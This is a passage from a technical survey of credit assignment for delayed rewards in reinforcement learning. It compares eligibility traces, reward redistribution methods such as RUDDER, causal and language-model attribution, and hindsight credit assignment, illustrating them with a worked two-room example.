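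They also analyse a way to reduce variance without shortening the return. In an environment without randomness of its own, a return differs from the state's value only because of the actions the policy happened to choose:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t = v^\pi(s_0) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{adv}^\pi(s_t,a_t).$$

Subtracting the advantages removes all of the variance except what comes from the environment. *Direct advantage estimation* does this by estimating the advantages and values together, but it uses more memory and computation.

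### Why credit should not skip the recent steps

A designer who knows that rewards always arrive ten steps late might want to credit only the step at that distance. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, show that this can fail badly. They write the target of an update in the general form

$$\hat{G}_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} h_i\, \gamma^i\, \delta_{t+i},$$

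where $h_i$ is the weight on the TD error $i$ steps later. The weights are $\lambda^i$ for TD(λ), while for an $n$-step return they are 1 for the first $n$ errors and 0 afterwards. In both cases they never increase with $i$. Daley and colleagues prove that any target whose weights never increase and never fall below zero leads to the correct values, under standard conditions.

Daley and colleagues give a counterexample with two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. At each step the agent stays in its state with probability 0.4 and otherwise switches. The learner ignores the immediate TD error and uses only the next one, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the estimates are 1 and −1. The average TD error is then −1.18 in the first state and +1.18 in the second. For an update to the first state, the expected next error is $0.6 \times 1.18 - 0.4 \times 1.18 = 0.236$, so the first estimate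 rises, away from 0. The second falls by the same reasoning, and the two drift apart without limit. Daley and colleagues find that this happens from almost every starting point.

The weights apply to TD errors, not rewards, so knowledge of the delay is hard to use when choosing them. In ordinary TD learning, the designer chooses how slowly the weights fall.

### Recency in the two-room example

Suppose the two-room learner keeps separate estimates for having skipped the inspection, having done it, and being in each room. The controller skips the inspection, goes through A and receives −10 on leaving. With a trace decay $\gamma\lambda$ of 0.8, A has weight 1 and the skipped inspection has weight 0.8. If all estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the estimate for A falls by 1 and the estimate for skipping falls by 0.8. Since $\gamma\lambda$ is at most 1, no setting can make the estimate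 for skipping fall more than the estimate for A within the episode.

Only contrasts between episodes can put the blame right. A large penalty follows every skipped inspection but only half the visits to A. How well the learner can use this contrast depends on $\lambda$, because its state in the room does not record the inspection. One-step TD moves the estimate for skipping towards the room's estimate, which is the same whether or not the controller inspected. With $\gamma = 1$, the estimates settle at these values:

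| $\lambda$ | After skipping | After inspecting | Apparent cost of skipping | Same cost if a coin toss decides the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −3.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −9.0 | −1.1 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 1 | −10.2 | −0.6 | 9.5 | 10 |

With a coin toss and one-step TD, the learner never learns that inspections matter. The gap of 1.4 in the log exists only because skipping is correlated with room A, which has the worse estimate. A longer trace compensates for the missing memory by carrying the penalty back past the room. If the room's state included the inspection record, the estimates would be the same for every $\lambda$.

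The estimates for the rooms themselves still settle at −5 and −2, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Once the learner stops visiting A, the trace for A is zero at every step, no matter how slowly traces fade.

### Expected and selective traces

An ordinary trace credits only what happened in the current episode. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) replaces it with an estimate of the average trace for the current state, so one update also reaches states that could have led to that state but did not this time. For example, if an agent opens a door with one key, picking up a spare key can also receive credit. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) describes a parameter $\eta$ that blends the two, from fully expected traces at 0 to ordinary traces at 1.

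This averaging depends on a state that captures the relevant history. In the two-room log, half the visits to A follow a skipped inspection. If the state contains only the room, a penalty in A gives skipping and inspecting an expected weight of 0.4 each, so both receive equal blame. An ordinary trace would assign blame only to the action actually taken.

Other methods give some states more weight. *Emphatic* traces weight each update by how heavily the estimates rely on other estimates. They are meant to keep learning stable when a learner combines traces with off-policy data and a neural network. They can also use an "interest" function that marks some states as more important. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that a hand-made interest function can introduce bias, and describe a version that learns the function during training and improved results in Atari games and simulated robot control.

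*Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed decay with a weight that depends on the state in which the agent acted, the state in which the reward arrived and the time between them. The learner adjusts these weights during training according to how much they improve the policy. In principle, such a weight could link a skipped inspection to a penalty and ignore the room in between. Zheng and colleagues report that learned weights often outperform competing methods.

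Another approach reduces the number of decisions that credit has to reach back across. An agent can learn *options*, which are short routines such as "pick up the key" or "open the door", and assign credit to whole routines. A hundred small movements may then become two or three decisions.

### When one reward covers a whole interval

Some environments give one reward for a stretch of behaviour. For example, a traffic-light controller may receive the average journey time only after the vehicles have passed through, long after any single light change. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) models this by dividing time into intervals. Each interval ends with a single reward that may depend on everything the agent did during it.

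An ordinary critic, the part of a learner that estimates action values, uses only the current state and action. These are not enough to predict the interval's reward, so the critic averages over whatever came earlier. In off-policy learning, the earlier steps often come from older versions of the policy, so the average describes behaviour the agent has given up. The two-room learner has this problem if it now always inspects but keeps training on the old log. Han and colleagues also construct an example in which the critic misleads the agent even when all the data come from the current policy. The critic's training targets are also noisy, because they jump between zero and the reward for a whole interval.

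They solve this by also giving the critic $\tau_{t_i:t}$, the sequence of states and actions from the start of the interval at step $t_i$ until just before step $t$. Its estimate becomes $Q(\tau_{t_i:t}, s_t, a_t)$. If the values are stored in a table and the data cover every possible sequence, the correct estimates are then the only solution, whichever policy produced the data.

The policy doesn't need this history if the reward meets a condition that Han and colleagues call *past-invariance*. Under this condition, how an interval begins doesn't change which of two continuations earns more, so the best action at each point doesn't depend on the earlier steps. The reward in the two rooms meets this condition because A is better by 1 with or without an inspection.

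Long histories are hard for a neural network to process, so the practical version splits the estimate into two parts:

$$Q(\tau_{t_i:t}, s_t, a_t) = H(\tau_{t_i:t}) + C(s_t, a_t).$$

Only $C$, the contribution of the current step, affects the policy updates, which makes them less noisy. In the two-room example, $H$ would be −10 after a skipped inspection and 0 after a completed one, while $C$ would be 0 for A and −1 for B. The learner would then prefer A even if it trained on the confounded log. This works only because the history includes the inspection, without which $H$ could not account for the penalty.

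Han and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that received a reward every 15 to 20 steps. All versions with the split outperformed the standard algorithm they were built on. With a reward every 20 steps, the method performed nearly as well as an agent that received a reward at every step. It also outperformed several earlier methods for delayed rewards, including RUDDER. However, Han and colleagues attribute RUDDER's poor results to its on-policy training, so the comparison with RUDDER is weak evidence about which method assigns credit better.

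### Settings and warning signs

The discount factor should be chosen first, because more training cannot make up for one that is too low. If the longest important delay is $D$ steps and the reward should keep a fraction $f$ of its weight over that delay, then $\gamma = f^{1/D}$. Keeping half the weight over 100 steps requires $\gamma \approx 0.993$, and keeping 90% requires $\gamma \approx 0.999$. In short episodes, $\gamma$ can be 1.

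The reach set by $\lambda$ can be shorter than the delay if the state includes the relevant information and the value estimates have time to become accurate. The common combination of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ gives an effective reach of $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, or about 17 steps. To check whether that is enough, a developer can train copies of the learner on the same data with different values of $\lambda$. With a complete state and plenty of data, their estimates should eventually agree. If they still differ, as in the two-room table, then probably either the state is missing relevant information or the value estimates are still inaccurate.

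A sign of too short a horizon is that the agent avoids actions that reduce reward early but increase it more later, even after trying them many times. If more training corrects the value estimates for early states, $\lambda$ was slowing their learning. If the estimates stop changing and the agent still avoids these actions, the discount factor is the more likely cause. The developer can confirm this with repeated runs from one simulator state, as in the earlier check of true credit, by recording the response function, which is the action's effect on average reward at each later step. Large effects more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after the action mean that the learner is discounting away real consequences.

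When the horizon is too long, an action's estimated advantage in a given state keeps changing sign between batches, and good actions lose credit whenever something unrelated goes wrong later. Results also differ widely between training runs, and larger batches help. Lowering $\lambda$ before $\gamma$ is usually better because it adds little bias when the value estimates are good. When data are easy to collect, a horizon that is somewhat too long is safer than one that is too short. Schulman and colleagues point out that more samples can overcome variance, while bias can leave a learner with a poor policy even with unlimited data.

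## Moving a late reward to the step that earned it

Longer traces and a higher discount factor help a late reward reach the action that caused it, but each error still updates the steps in between as well. *Reward redistribution* instead changes the rewards, moving each part of the return to the step that caused it while keeping the episode's total the same, so the learner faces little or no delay.

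### Paying for a change in the forecast

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, does this by *return decomposition*. A neural network reads an episode step by step and predicts the final return after each step. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$ and $g_0$ the prediction before the first action, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

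A step that doesn't change the forecast gets no reward, however close it is to the end. The rewards add up to $g_T - g_0$. Because a real network's forecasts are imperfect, RUDDER adds a final reward equal to the actual return minus the sum of the other rewards.

Each episode then keeps its exact total reward, which is enough for the paper's first theorem to hold. A policy's expected return is an average of episode totals, so if no total changes, the best policy doesn't change either. This is true even if the network is badly trained, but it requires $\gamma = 1$, because with discounting a reward counts for more when it comes earlier.

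The second theorem concerns an ideal redistribution, one that leaves no expected reward for later. For a task that pays only at the end, and for one particular policy, this happens exactly when the average payment at each step equals the change in action value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The redistributed rewards still to come add up to the final return minus the current forecast. If the forecast is the true average of the possible returns, that difference averages zero, so the forecast does not rise or fall on average.

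An action value normally has two parts, the immediate reward and the expected future reward. When the second part is zero, the learner only has to average the immediate rewards. According to the third theorem, this average is $q^\pi(s,a) - \psi(s)$. Because the offset $\psi(s)$ depends only on the state, the advantages are the same as in the original task.

The ideal redistributed reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one, so the equation behind ordinary TD learning generally no longer holds. The forecasts are also specific to one policy and go out of date as the learner improves, so RUDDER keeps training its network alongside the policy. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same optimality condition to segments of a language model's reasoning, which belongs in the later section on language models.

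### Redistributing the penalty in the two-room example

Suppose the network trains on the two-room log and sees whether the controller inspected. Its forecast starts at −3.5, the average return. After a skipped inspection the average is $(25 \times -10 + 5 \times -11)/30 = -10.17$, and after a completed one it is −0.64. Entering the room settles the rest:

| Episode | Forecast at the start, after the inspection decision, after the room | Payment for the decision | Payment for the room |
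|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, then A | −3.5, −10.17, −10 | −6.67 | +0.17 |
| Skipped, then B | −3.5, −10.17, −11 | −6.67 | −0.83 |
| Done, then A | −3.5, −0.64, 0 | +2.86 | +0.64 |
| Done, then B | −3.5, −0.64, −1 | +2.86 | −0.36 |

The starting forecast of −3.5 is the same in every episode, so it doesn't affect any choice. The loss from skipping the inspection is now assigned to that step, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's whether or not the controller inspected.

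A learner that still records only the room would also rank A above B, with an average credit of +0.40 for A and −0.40 for B. The gap of 0.81 is smaller than the true difference of 1 because each credit is measured against what the controller usually did next. After a skip, the controller usually entered A, so A is only slightly better than that average.

Now suppose the network's input omits the inspection. Its forecast stays at −3.5 until the controller enters a room, then moves to −5 for A or −2 for B. Redistribution gives room A −1.5 and room B +1.5, the same wrong advantages that the learner computed from the raw log. The final correction after A is −5 or +5, depending on the hidden inspection, and averages zero, so redistribution doesn't remove the confounding.

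This doesn't contradict the first theorem. Every episode still has its original total reward, and always going to A would still earn 1 more than always going to B. The theorem guarantees that the best policy remains the best, but a learner that estimates values from a confounded log can still fail to find it.

### Keeping later states from taking the credit

A network can also predict returns perfectly without moving any reward to an earlier step. Suppose the last state in an episode includes a "not inspected" flag. The network can ignore the skipped inspection when it happens and predict the penalty from the flag instead. Its forecast then jumps at the last step, so the reward arrives as late as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the *explaining away* problem. It is hard to avoid by choosing a better state, because a state that makes the final reward predictable has to store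 what happened earlier.

Their solution is to give the network the differences between successive states. The flag changes only once, when the controller skips, so the network must register the change at that moment. It must also predict the final return at every step. In one recent implementation, by Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, the training loss is

$$(g_T - G)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_t (g_t - G)^2,$$

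with both returns and predictions rescaled and $\lambda = 0.5$. The second term, whose $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the trace parameter, rewards an early correct forecast.

RUDDER uses an LSTM because the predictions of a network with memory tend to change only when it stores something new. Successive predictions therefore share most of their errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network that processed each step separately would make a slightly different error each time, and the learner would receive these differences as spurious rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered methods that trace the final prediction back to its inputs, but these use information from later in the episode and tend to produce noisy rewards. The next section covers Shapley values, another way to divide a prediction among its inputs, alongside other counterfactual methods.

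### What RUDDER achieved

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness in a rival method. In the task designed to challenge reward shaping, an agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid. If it starts by moving up and then right, it receives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. If it starts any other way, it receives 50 immediately and nothing later. Moves after the second don't affect the return, so the agent must learn to connect the final 150 to two decisions made about 18 steps earlier. In another task, an agent can either defuse a time bomb, which gives a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode half the time, or run away and collect small immediate rewards.

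The RUDDER paper measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return, over 100 trials per setting. RUDDER needed fewer episodes than Monte Carlo learning, Q-learning with traces and reward shaping in every setting where they were compared, and the largest p-value was below $10^{-8}$. The paper describes this advantage as exponential in the delay, but its figures for the rival methods don't show exponential growth, as the previous section explained.

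The Atari results were more mixed. They added RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and trained both versions on 52 games for 200 million frames each. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and plain PPO in 20. At the end of training RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and PPO in 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The gains were much larger in four games that the researchers selected because high scores there depend on delayed rewards:

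| Game | RUDDER | PPO | Delay in frames | Delayed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 | Striking the pins |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 | Navigating the map |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 | Finding treasure |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 | Collecting divers |

Each score averages three training runs. In Bowling, the network moved reward from the end of the episode to the moments when the agent steered the ball towards the pins. The results are good evidence that redistribution helps when delay is the main obstacle, but only weak evidence that it helps in other cases. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the extra network adds training time, works poorly on very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

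### How reward shaping differs

An older method, *potential-based reward shaping*, leaves the original rewards in place and adds new ones. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that says how promising it looks, and pays the learner for changes in it:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Under potential-based shaping, an agent that loops back to an earlier state loses whatever shaping reward it gained along the way. Arbitrary bonuses lack this property, so an agent may learn to collect them repeatedly instead of finishing the task. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the start and end of the episode, the shaping terms cancel and the total reward stays the same. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (2026) uses this form to train a conversational agent. A turn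 earns reward when it raises the potential, and the last turn receives the outcome minus the credit already assigned.

Shaping can assign credit as well as an ideal redistribution if its potential predicts the return well enough. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that it can't, because it keeps the original late reward, and this is true of a potential that doesn't anticipate the return. Take RUDDER's forecasts for the two rooms, measured from the starting value of −3.5, as the potential. In an episode with a skipped inspection and room A, the potential goes from 0 to −6.67 after the skip, to −6.5 after the room, and back to 0 on leaving. The shaped rewards are −6.67 for the skip, +0.17 for the room and $-10 + 6.5 = -3.5$ for the exit. The exit reward is −3.5 in all four kinds of episode, so it carries no information about either decision.

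The source of the potential therefore matters in practice. A designer who knows the task can write one without any training data. A wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can slow learning or lead the agent toward poor actions for a long time. RUDDER instead learns its forecast from finished episodes and revises it as the policy changes.

### Treating the return as a sum

Several later methods drop the running forecast and assume that the return is, at least roughly, a sum of rewards that each depend on one state and action. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, fit a reward function $\hat r$ by minimising

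$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Evaluating every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation. Their method therefore picks $K$ steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies by $T/K$ to estimate the whole sum. They prove that this adds a penalty to the loss on how much the predicted rewards vary within an episode. The penalty shrinks as $K$ grows and vanishes when $K = T$. If $K = 1$ and all episodes have equal length, each step receives the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$. This extreme is called *uniform redistribution*, and an earlier method used it on its own.

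The two rooms show why the choice of $K$ can matter. When the reward function receives the inspection decision and the room as two separate steps, the full sum fits all four kinds of episode exactly, with −10 for skipping, −1 for room B and 0 for the other choices. Confounding does no harm here because the fit accounts for the inspection. With the same data, uniform redistribution assigns −2.5 to A and −1 to B, so it still ranks the wrong room higher. If the data lack the inspection, the full sum also ranks the rooms wrongly, with A below B by 3.

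Ren and colleagues tested the method on Episodic MuJoCo, the simulated-robot benchmark with one reward at the end, using $K = 64$ and 30 runs per task. It generally learned faster and reached better policies than the alternatives, including RUDDER and uniform redistribution. A version without the penalty did worse in most tasks, so some smoothing helped. The final reward in these tasks is a sum of per-step rewards, which suits the method.

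A model that splits the return into a sum of per-step rewards can also fit the returns perfectly without moving any reward earlier. In the key-and-door task, if the state records whether the agent holds the key, the model can assign the entire reward to opening the door. RUDDER would raise its forecast of the return when the agent picks up the key and assign the increase to that step as reward. Splitting the return this way works best when the agent earned rewards throughout the episode but the environment gave only the total.

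In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) add a causal model to the same assumption. Their method learns which components of the state and action affect each step's reward and which affect the next state. The policy's input is then limited to the components that affect reward, directly or through later states. They prove that this structure and the hidden per-step rewards can be identified from data if there are no unobserved confounders and other conditions hold.

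The researchers tested the method on eight simulated-robot tasks with five runs each. It scored about 15,000 points in HalfCheetah, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and about 6,500 in Ant, compared with 6,000. Only the first 27 or so of Ant's 111 state components carry information. When the researchers added noise to the rest, the new method's score held steady while the others fell. However, its performance is sensitive to the strength of its bias toward a simple causal structure. In the Swimmer task, the average score after a million steps was 159 with no such bias, 262 with a moderate one and 158 with a strong one, and individual runs varied widely.

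"Causal" here refers to relations among recorded variables. If the two-room log omits the inspection, the method's assumption fails, and the causal model can't attribute the reward to the inspection instead of the room. Zhang and colleagues name confounding as a limitation.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, assume instead that similar steps earn similar rewards. A Gaussian process expresses this through a kernel, a function that says how strongly two rewards go together. Their main kernel is

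$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two state-action pairs and $\ell$ sets how far the similarity reaches. For each step, the training target is the episode's return minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps. Every step in an episode therefore has the same error, namely the return minus the total prediction, and the kernel only decides how to share it out. A step that closely resembles many others in the episode gets a smaller share.

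The method beat plain learning, uniform redistribution and randomised decomposition on four robot tasks with five runs each. Xiao and Yu say they chose these four because not every task in the collection suits the assumption. The main kernel did best in three of the four and worst in Walker2d, and no single starting value of $\ell$ worked for all of them. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* had already used Gaussian processes in 2019 to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones, although Xiao and Yu call their own work the first, as far as they know, to use them for reward redistribution. In the 2019 paper, policies trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as policies trained on the true immediate rewards in 7 of 9 games.

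The similarity assumption is risky for a learner prone to avoidance. If a safe state resembles a dangerous one, the kernel makes their estimated rewards more similar, much as a neural network spreads blame to similar states.

RUDDER's poor reputation on robot tasks is based on few direct tests. Han and colleagues found that it did poorly. Ren and colleagues found the same and also pointed to its need for fresh data from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues then left RUDDER out because newer methods had beaten it, and Xiao and Yu did the same. None of these comparisons uses the kind of task RUDDER was built for, in which one early action determines a much later reward.

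### Linking distant moments through memory

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes *temporal value transport*, a method that connects a late reward directly to an earlier step. The agent stores a summary of each step and searches these memories when it predicts reward. If it recalls an early step while predicting a later reward, the method gives that step credit for the later value and gives none of this credit to the steps in between.

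The motivation is noise from unrelated rewards, such as the apples in Key-to-Door. Hung and colleagues study tasks of that shape, in which the agent's action in an opening phase pays off only in a final phase, after the distractor rewards. They estimate the strength of the learning signal for the opening, relative to its noise, as

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big[\sum_{\text{distractor}} r_t\big]\,C(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no distractor}]},$$

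where $\Delta\theta$ is the policy update and $C(\theta)$ doesn't depend on the rewards. When the distractor rewards vary a lot, the ratio falls in proportion to their variance.

They showed the effect with an agent that had the memory but not value transport. It had to find a coloured square in a small maze, collect apples for 30 seconds and then choose the matching square. When the apples were worth nothing and the discount factor was close enough to 1, the agent learned the task. It learned more slowly when a random number of apples gave one point each, and when the variance of the apple rewards was higher still, it didn't learn the task at all. In an easier version, the square was in front of the agent at the start. At the beginning of the final phase, one of the agent's memory searches landed almost entirely on the first few steps of the episode, so recall can find the right moment across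 a long gap.

However, the agent recalls whatever helps it predict the return. In a log without the inspection, the memory of entering A predicts a low return, so the method would blame that step. The method also adds the transported value to the reward, which changes the total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same and doesn't bring expected future rewards close to zero.

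*Synthetic returns*, which David Raposo and others proposed in 2021, learn the links by regression. The model predicts each reward from the states that came before it:

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t).$$

Here $b$ is the current state's contribution, $c(s_k)$ is an earlier state's contribution, and $g$ switches past contributions on or off. The learner then receives $c(s_k)$ as an extra reward on reaching state $s_k$. Like the other sums, this sum can separate the skip from the room if the states record the inspection. It can't represent a reward that depends on a particular combination of earlier events, because each event contributes separately. The extra reward again changes the episode's total reward.

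### Naming the causes

Two proposals from October 2026 try to identify the responsible steps explicitly. Selvakumar's method, *causal-chain bookmarking*, has one version for small, fully recorded tasks and another for language models. The version for small tasks counts how often each component of the state changes after each action. If the rates differ between actions by more than chance would explain, it treats that component as under the agent's control. It ignores components that vary at random. It then "bookmarks" the decisions that precede changes in the controlled components and averages the full return for each action at those decisions, without moving the rewards to earlier steps.

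The test task was a version of RUDDER's watch-repair example, in which an agent sees one of four brands of watch, decides whether to repair it and learns the profit 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, bookmarking needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER needed 3,327. Bookmarking also classified all five state components correctly in every run.

Nineteen of the 20 bookmarking runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes, and the other took 7,757. Much of this regularity comes from the procedure, which tries each action at least 60 times for each brand, taking at least 480 episodes, and uses a stopping rule based on an average over 750. The comparison shows that a method built for tasks with one early decision and a small table of states can beat a general-purpose network on such tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which many decisions interact.

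The second version uses a rule of thumb, because nobody can track every component of a conversation. It marks the turns in which a language model's tool call changes something, and gives more weight to those whose results resemble the final result. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the success rate rose from 35% to 46%. These figures match 17 and 22 successes in 48 attempts, from one training run per method. Success fell slightly on the easiest tasks, and neither agent solved any of the hardest. Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration, and reports that a logged setting in the baseline run contradicts the run's recorded behaviour. Others would need to resolve this contradiction before they could repeat the run exactly.

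Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read an episode and name the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight $w$ for each. If an outcome carries reward $m$, a cited event $c$ receives

$$m\,\frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}.$$

A method can move reward from an event to that event's own causes, so credit travels back along a chain while the total stays the same. In one episode of Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the first pass divided a final reward of 4 among collecting wood, making a sword and mining stone. A second pass moved part of it to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which the first pass had missed.

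With all Crafter rewards withheld until the end, plain PPO stayed near the level of random play. The new method did better than LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to help split the return, and scored about twice as high as LaRe when episodes could last 1,000 steps. That comparison used a single pass, so it doesn't test the chains. In WordCraft, where an agent combines items to create new ones, all methods solved the task with two combinations, but only the new method solved the one with three. It performed nearly as well as a version given the true recipes. In both games, the language model supplies prior knowledge that PPO must gain by trial and error, so the gains could be smaller in an unfamiliar domain.

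The recommendation experiments in the same paper are harder to interpret. In a simulated video service, the average return rose from 3.8 to 6.7, and to 13.2 with a longer memory. But the explanations were used there in a rule that blocked recommendations likely to bore the user, not to redistribute reward. In tests on logged data from the same service, a version of the method improved one measure of accuracy by 2 percentage points, while LaRe did better on measures of ranking.

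The language model can cite only events in the record. If the record shows the two rooms but not the inspection, the model might correctly judge that a room can't cause such a penalty, and cite nothing. The method would then leave the penalty at the exit, where it still counts towards the return from A, so the learner would still prefer B.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what has to be true for them to work:

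| Method | Main assumption | Keeps each episode's total |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | A network can forecast the return from the recorded steps | Yes, with the final correction |
| Randomised decomposition | The return is roughly a sum of per-step rewards | As far as the model fits |
| Causal redistribution | The same, with no hidden confounder | As far as the model fits |
| Gaussian process | The same, with similar rewards for similar steps | As far as the model fits |
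| Temporal value transport | The agent recalls the moments that mattered | No |
| Synthetic returns | Earlier states contribute separately to later rewards | No |
| Bookmarking in small tasks | The record is complete and shows what actions control | Leaves rewards in place |
| Explanations from a language model | The model can recognise the causes | Yes |

RUDDER, or another method that links distant moments, is a good choice when one early decision seems likely to matter. If the late reward is just the sum of rewards earned along the way, randomised decomposition is simpler and has better results on robot tasks. Before training a policy on the new rewards, it is worth checking them on a few episodes with a known cause. It also takes little work to refit the reward model with an extra variable, such as the inspection. If adding the inspection moves the blame from the room to the skip, the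 original redistribution was confounded.

Including the inspection in the data can also end persistent avoidance. The learner that now controls the machine always inspects and goes to B. If it refits a sum of rewards to the old log with the inspection included, the model assigns rewards of 0 to A and −1 to B. A learner that acts on these rewards returns to A without needing a lucky visit. If the data omit the inspection, it stays in B.

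## Asking what would have happened otherwise

RUDDER credits a step for any change in the forecast return, even a change caused by chance. Another family of methods compares the learner's action with the actions it could have taken instead. Some do this statistically, by checking whether an action becomes more likely once the outcome is known. Others replay the episode with a different action but the same random events.

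### What an outcome reveals about an action

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) compares two probabilities. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The hindsight probability $h(a \mid s, G)$ is the probability that the learner had chosen $a$, given that the return $G$ followed. If the two are equal, the return gives no information about whether the learner chose $a$, so $a$ deserves no credit for it.

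The formula for the advantage follows from Bayes' rule. The value of a state is the average of all returns that can follow it, and multiplying and dividing by $P(G \mid s,a)$ turns this into an average over the episodes that began with $a$:

$$v^\pi(s) = \sum_G G\,P(G \mid s) = \sum_G G\,\frac{P(G \mid s)}{P(G \mid s,a)}\,P(G \mid s,a).$$

Bayes' rule says that $P(G \mid s,a) = h(a \mid s,G)\,P(G \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$, so the fraction equals $\pi(a \mid s)/h(a \mid s,G)$. Subtracting this expression from the action value gives

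$$\mathrm{adv}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\right) G \;\middle|\; s, a\right].$$

If the learner picks an action half the time, but picked it in 80% of the episodes that ended with a certain return, the action gets $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 37.5\%$ of that return as credit. The learner can estimate the second probability, $h$, with an ordinary classifier that predicts the action from the state and the return.

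A second version conditions on later states instead of the return. It weights each later reward by $h(a \mid s, s')/\pi(a \mid s)$, where $s'$ is the state in which the reward arrived. It then averages over all episodes from $s$, whichever action the learner took, so a single episode can update the estimates for several actions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, averaging over 100 runs. In Shortcut, every state in a chain offers a slow action and a jump straight to the goal. The state version learned to jump sooner than an ordinary policy-gradient learner, and its estimate for the jump stayed more accurate when the policy rarely jumped. In Delayed Effect, the first choice decides the final reward, but the states in between look alike. A learner that bootstrapped from those states failed. Monte Carlo learning succeeded until the researchers added noise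 to the intermediate rewards, and the state version performed best with that noise. The return version did about as well as Monte Carlo learning, because it had to model the noise too. The third task is an ambiguous bandit with no delay, in which two actions usually lead to two different states with overlapping rewards. Both versions beat the policy gradient there, but only the return version still beat it when the learner could not see which state it had reached.

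The formula does not explain all of the benefit. With exact hindsight probabilities, a bootstrapping learner would learn nothing about the first choice from the look-alike states in Delayed Effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the benefit in that case to the hindsight classifier, which changes faster than the policy during training.

The return formula also requires that every return possible from a state can follow the action in question. The two-room example breaks this condition because returns of −10 and 0 occur only in A, and −11 and −1 only in B. The hindsight probability of the chosen room is therefore always 1. Suppose the learner chooses the room at random, taking A 30% of the time, and the controller has skipped the inspection in 30% of episodes regardless of the room. The true advantages are +0.7 for A and −0.3 for B, but the formula gives $0.7 \times -3 = -2.1$ for A and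 $0.3 \times -4 = -1.2$ for B, so the learner moves towards B. Whenever A's share is below 3/7, the update lowers it further, so the formula itself can produce persistent avoidance of A. Harutyunyan and colleagues sorted returns into a few bins, which can restore the condition, but a bin that holds both −10 and −11 hides the difference between the rooms.

### Credit for rewards instead of states

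Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), also report that the return version is biased in many relevant environments, even with exact hindsight probabilities. Their own method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, builds on the state version. For each later reward it asks how much the action changed the chance of that particular outcome $u$:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

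Here $U_{t+k}$ is the outcome $k$ steps later, and Bayes' rule connects the two forms. A coefficient of 0 means the action made no difference, and a positive one means it made the outcome more likely.

In the two-room log, take $u$ to be the 10-point penalty. The controller entered A in half of all episodes but in 25 of the 30 with a penalty. If the state omits the inspection, A's coefficient is

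$$\frac{0.833}{0.5} - 1 = 0.67,$$

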